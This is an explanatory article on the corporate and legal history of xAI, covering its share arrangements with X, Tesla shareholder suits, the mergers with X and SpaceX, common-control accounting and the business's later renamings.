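In November 2023, Musk posted that investors in X would own 25 percent of xAI. He could have arranged this in at least two ways. X.AI Corp. could have issued shares to X Holdings Corp., making the social network's parent a part-owner of the AI company. It could also have issued shares directly to X's investors, so that the two businesses shared many shareholders but neither owned part of the other.

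The Form D that X.AI Corp. filed the next month does not show which route he chose, or whether the transfer had happened by then. It lists four unnamed buyers, far fewer than the number of X's shareholders. If X's investors received their shares as a gift, those shares might not appear on the form, because its figures cover sales. The 25 percent is therefore best treated as a promise by the man who controlled both companies. It is also unclear whether X's investors would keep a quarter of xAI as it sold more shares to others.

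xAI was a new company with no customers of its own, but it could sell its first product, Grok, through X, an established social network. It unveiled Grok on 4 November 2023 and planned to offer it to subscribers on X's most expensive plan, Premium+. In March 2024 it extended access to all Premium subscribers. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public offering, describes X as a "foundational distribution and data engine" for the AI products. The prospectus dates from after the companies had merged, so it doesn't show what, if anything, X.AI Corp. paid X Corp. for this help in 2023.

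Tesla's role is more contentious. In December 2023 Musk had Nvidia send X 12,000 H100 processors reserved for Tesla. In exchange, Tesla was to get chips that X had ordered for later delivery. When this became public in June 2024, Musk said that Tesla had nowhere to turn the processors on and that they would have sat in a warehouse. If so, Tesla may have lost little by waiting. Because the chips went to X, the swap alone does not show how many xAI used.

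Tesla also earned $430.1 million in revenue from xAI in 2025, mostly by selling it Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla Reveals $573M in Transactions With Musk's Companies*. In January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI and signed a framework for possible joint AI projects, although Musk had previously claimed that Tesla did not need xAI to build AI products (Electrek, 2026).

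### The Tesla shareholders' suits

By then Tesla shareholders had been arguing in court for a year and a half that xAI should never have been a separate business. They filed derivative suits, in which shareholders sue a company's leaders on the company's behalf and any damages usually go to the company. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026) summarises three of them, all from May and June 2024. The first, by the investor Michael Perry, originally concerned insider trading. The other two were partly or mainly about xAI:

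| | Rhode Island suit | Cleveland Bakers suit |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 10 June 2024 | 13 June 2024 |
| Lead plaintiff | Employees' Retirement System of Rhode Island | Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund |
| The business itself | Musk took an opportunity that belonged to Tesla by founding and investing in xAI | Musk breached his duties to Tesla by founding and running xAI |
| Staff | He hired Tesla employees to work for Twitter and xAI | He hired Tesla employees to work for xAI |
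| Other resources | No separate xAI claim in the court's summary | He diverted microchips to X and xAI, and used Tesla's data to develop xAI's software and hardware |
| Tesla's board | It failed to monitor compliance with the company's code of ethics | It failed to oversee Musk's conduct |

The Cleveland Bakers complaint called it "preposterous" that the head of a large public company could start a competitor and divert talent and resources to it with his board's evident approval, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024).

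The claim about a lost opportunity goes back to the founding in March 2023. Under Delaware law, directors and officers may not take for themselves a business opportunity that properly belongs to their company. Courts ask, among other things, whether the company could have afforded the opportunity, whether it fell within the company's line of business and whether the company had an interest in it or could reasonably expect to get it. The shareholders would have to show more than that Tesla would have liked to own xAI.

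Musk and the other directors disputed this point when they asked the court to dismiss the suits in April 2025. They argued that the shareholders had failed to show that Tesla had "any legitimate interest" in developing an AI chatbot. They described the remaining complaints as disagreements with routine business decisions that had brought nobody an unfair profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors* (2025). They also pointed to Tesla shareholders' large returns.

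The argument that chatbots fall outside Tesla's business is reasonable, since Tesla sells cars and batteries. But X.AI Corp. had no chatbot in March 2023, and by July Musk was describing a much broader research company. According to the lawsuits, he had tried and failed to merge Tesla with OpenAI before he started xAI. If so, he once thought general AI research would fit inside Tesla. That would help the shareholders argue that xAI was in Tesla's line of business, though an abandoned merger plan gives Tesla no automatic claim to a company founded years later.

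The staffing claim has some support from xAI's own launch page, which listed Ross Nordeen as coming from Tesla. But he was one of eleven staff members, and an employee changing jobs does not in itself show that Musk misused Tesla's resources. The chip claim is more specific, but the shareholders would still have to show that the delay harmed Tesla.

No court has considered the merits of these allegations. On 13 April 2026 Vice Chancellor Bonnie W. David dismissed all three suits because they were filed in the wrong state. Tesla had announced in April 2024 that it wanted to move its legal home from Delaware to Texas and adopt a bylaw requiring derivative suits to be brought in Texas courts. Shareholders approved the move on 13 June 2024, a few hours after the Cleveland Bakers suit was filed.

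The plaintiffs objected that they had followed the bylaws in force when they filed. David answered that Tesla had announced the new rule before any of them sued, and that it took effect before the defendants appeared in court. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had misled shareholders to win the vote. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects "Race to the Courthouse"* (2026) notes that they did not argue that anyone had been misled about the Texas court rule itself.

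The shareholders appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 13 May 2026 (Price, *Tesla Shareholders Appeal Suit Dismissal Tied To Texas Move*, 2026). The appeal appears to be undecided. If they lose, they can sue in Texas, but that state has made such cases far harder to bring, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). A judge may therefore never decide whether Musk should have offered the AI business to Tesla in 2023.

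### The mergers of 2025 and 2026

While those suits were pending, Musk put the AI business and the social network under one owner. SpaceX's prospectus dates this merger to 28 March 2025, when xAI acquired X Holdings Corp. The prospectus uses "xAI" for X.AI Holdings Corp., a holding company, and its subsidiaries. The new parent company was X.AI Holdings Corp., not the X.AI Corp. founded in March 2023, though news reports were right that the AI business had bought X.

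TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO*, which draws on Nevada filings and press reports, concludes that the holding company probably had one subsidiary for AI and another for X. That would have made sister companies of X.AI Corp. and X Corp., which had been registered on the same day two years earlier.

Shareholders of both companies received shares and no cash. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting its debts. At those values, X's owners would have received about 29 percent of the combined company (33 divided by 113). This stake was separate from the 25 percent that Musk had promised them in 2023 and would have been in addition to any xAI shares they already held.

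SpaceX acquired the holding company on 2 February 2026, again for shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026), the AI business had billions of dollars in debt at the time and little revenue compared with SpaceX, and much of that revenue came from Musk's other companies.

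TaxProf Blog reconstructs the likely mechanics in two steps:

1. SpaceX set up a temporary subsidiary, which merged into X.AI Holdings Corp. The holding company survived, now under SpaceX's ownership, and its shareholders received SpaceX shares.
2. X.AI Holdings Corp. then merged into a new Nevada limited liability company (LLC), also under SpaceX. The LLC survived and the corporation ceased to exist.

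An LLC protects its owner from its debts much as a corporation does, but for US tax purposes it can be treated as part of its owner. The structure could therefore shield SpaceX from xAI's debts while making it easier for the deal to qualify as tax-free. This reconstruction is an inference, but it is consistent with the glossary in SpaceX's prospectus, which names the holding company as X.AI Holdings Corp. before the merger and X.AI Holdings LLC afterwards.

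### Common control

In its prospectus, SpaceX presents its past results as if xAI and X had already belonged to it, on the grounds that both mergers were between "entities under common control".

When one company buys another from unrelated owners, American accounting rules normally require the buyer to record what it bought at current market value. The buyer includes the other company's sales and losses only from the day of the purchase. If the same person already controls both companies, accountants treat the deal as a reorganization of businesses under that person's control. They keep the existing book values and rewrite, or "recast", the earlier accounts to combine the businesses for the period when that person controlled both.

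SpaceX's accounts for 2025 thus include a full year of xAI, although SpaceX did not acquire it until February 2026. On this basis, SpaceX had a net loss of $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The AI business, including X, had an operating loss of about $6.4 billion that year. These figures cover a different set of businesses from earlier reports about SpaceX's finances.

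The companies evidently had Musk in common. Axios reported that before SpaceX sold shares to the public, he held 85.1 percent of its votes through a class of shares with ten votes each. TaxProf Blog cites reports that he owned more than half of both SpaceX and xAI. X.AI Corp. could be under common control with SpaceX without Musk owning all of either company, and still be a separate legal entity with its own investors, debts and board.

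It also left no independent party in charge on either side when the companies agreed on a price. According to TaxProf Blog, the $250 billion valuation came without an investment bank's opinion that the terms were fair. Such an opinion would have been an outside check.

The accounting treatment is evidence that Musk controlled the AI business before SpaceX bought it. The recast accounts cover financial periods and do not include X.AI Corp.'s first share register, so they cannot be used to determine how many of the company's shares he held on 9 March 2023.

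### What became of the 2023 corporation

The business has changed its name twice since the SpaceX merger. Musk announced in May 2026 that xAI would no longer be a separate company, and in July it became SpaceXAI. On 4 October, after President Trump had told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, Musk agreed to change the name again. SpaceXAI LLC applied to trademark SpaceXSI the same day. By late October the terms of service named SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company based in Austin, Texas.

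A corporation cannot become an LLC just by changing its name, so name changes alone cannot explain the three successive names that start with X.AI Corp. Under Nevada law, the two main ways to make that change are conversion, in which the same legal entity continues in a new form, and merger, in which the old entity ends and the survivor takes over its property and debts.

The evidence of a merger into an LLC concerns the parent company, X.AI Holdings Corp. When a parent merges into another company, its subsidiaries can continue unchanged under the new owner, so X.AI Corp., founded in March 2023, may have survived the SpaceX deal intact. The December 2024 Form D shows that it was still a Nevada corporation three months before the merger with X.

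SpaceXAI LLC could therefore be X.AI Corp. converted into an LLC, or a company that absorbed it. It could also be X.AI Holdings LLC or another subsidiary under a new name, in which case X.AI Corp. might still exist as its subsidiary or sister company. The prospectus and the later names do not show which happened.

Nevada's register should show whether X.AI Corp. converted or merged, because either step requires a filing with the Secretary of State. If neither took place, X.AI Corp. should still have its own entry and annual lists.
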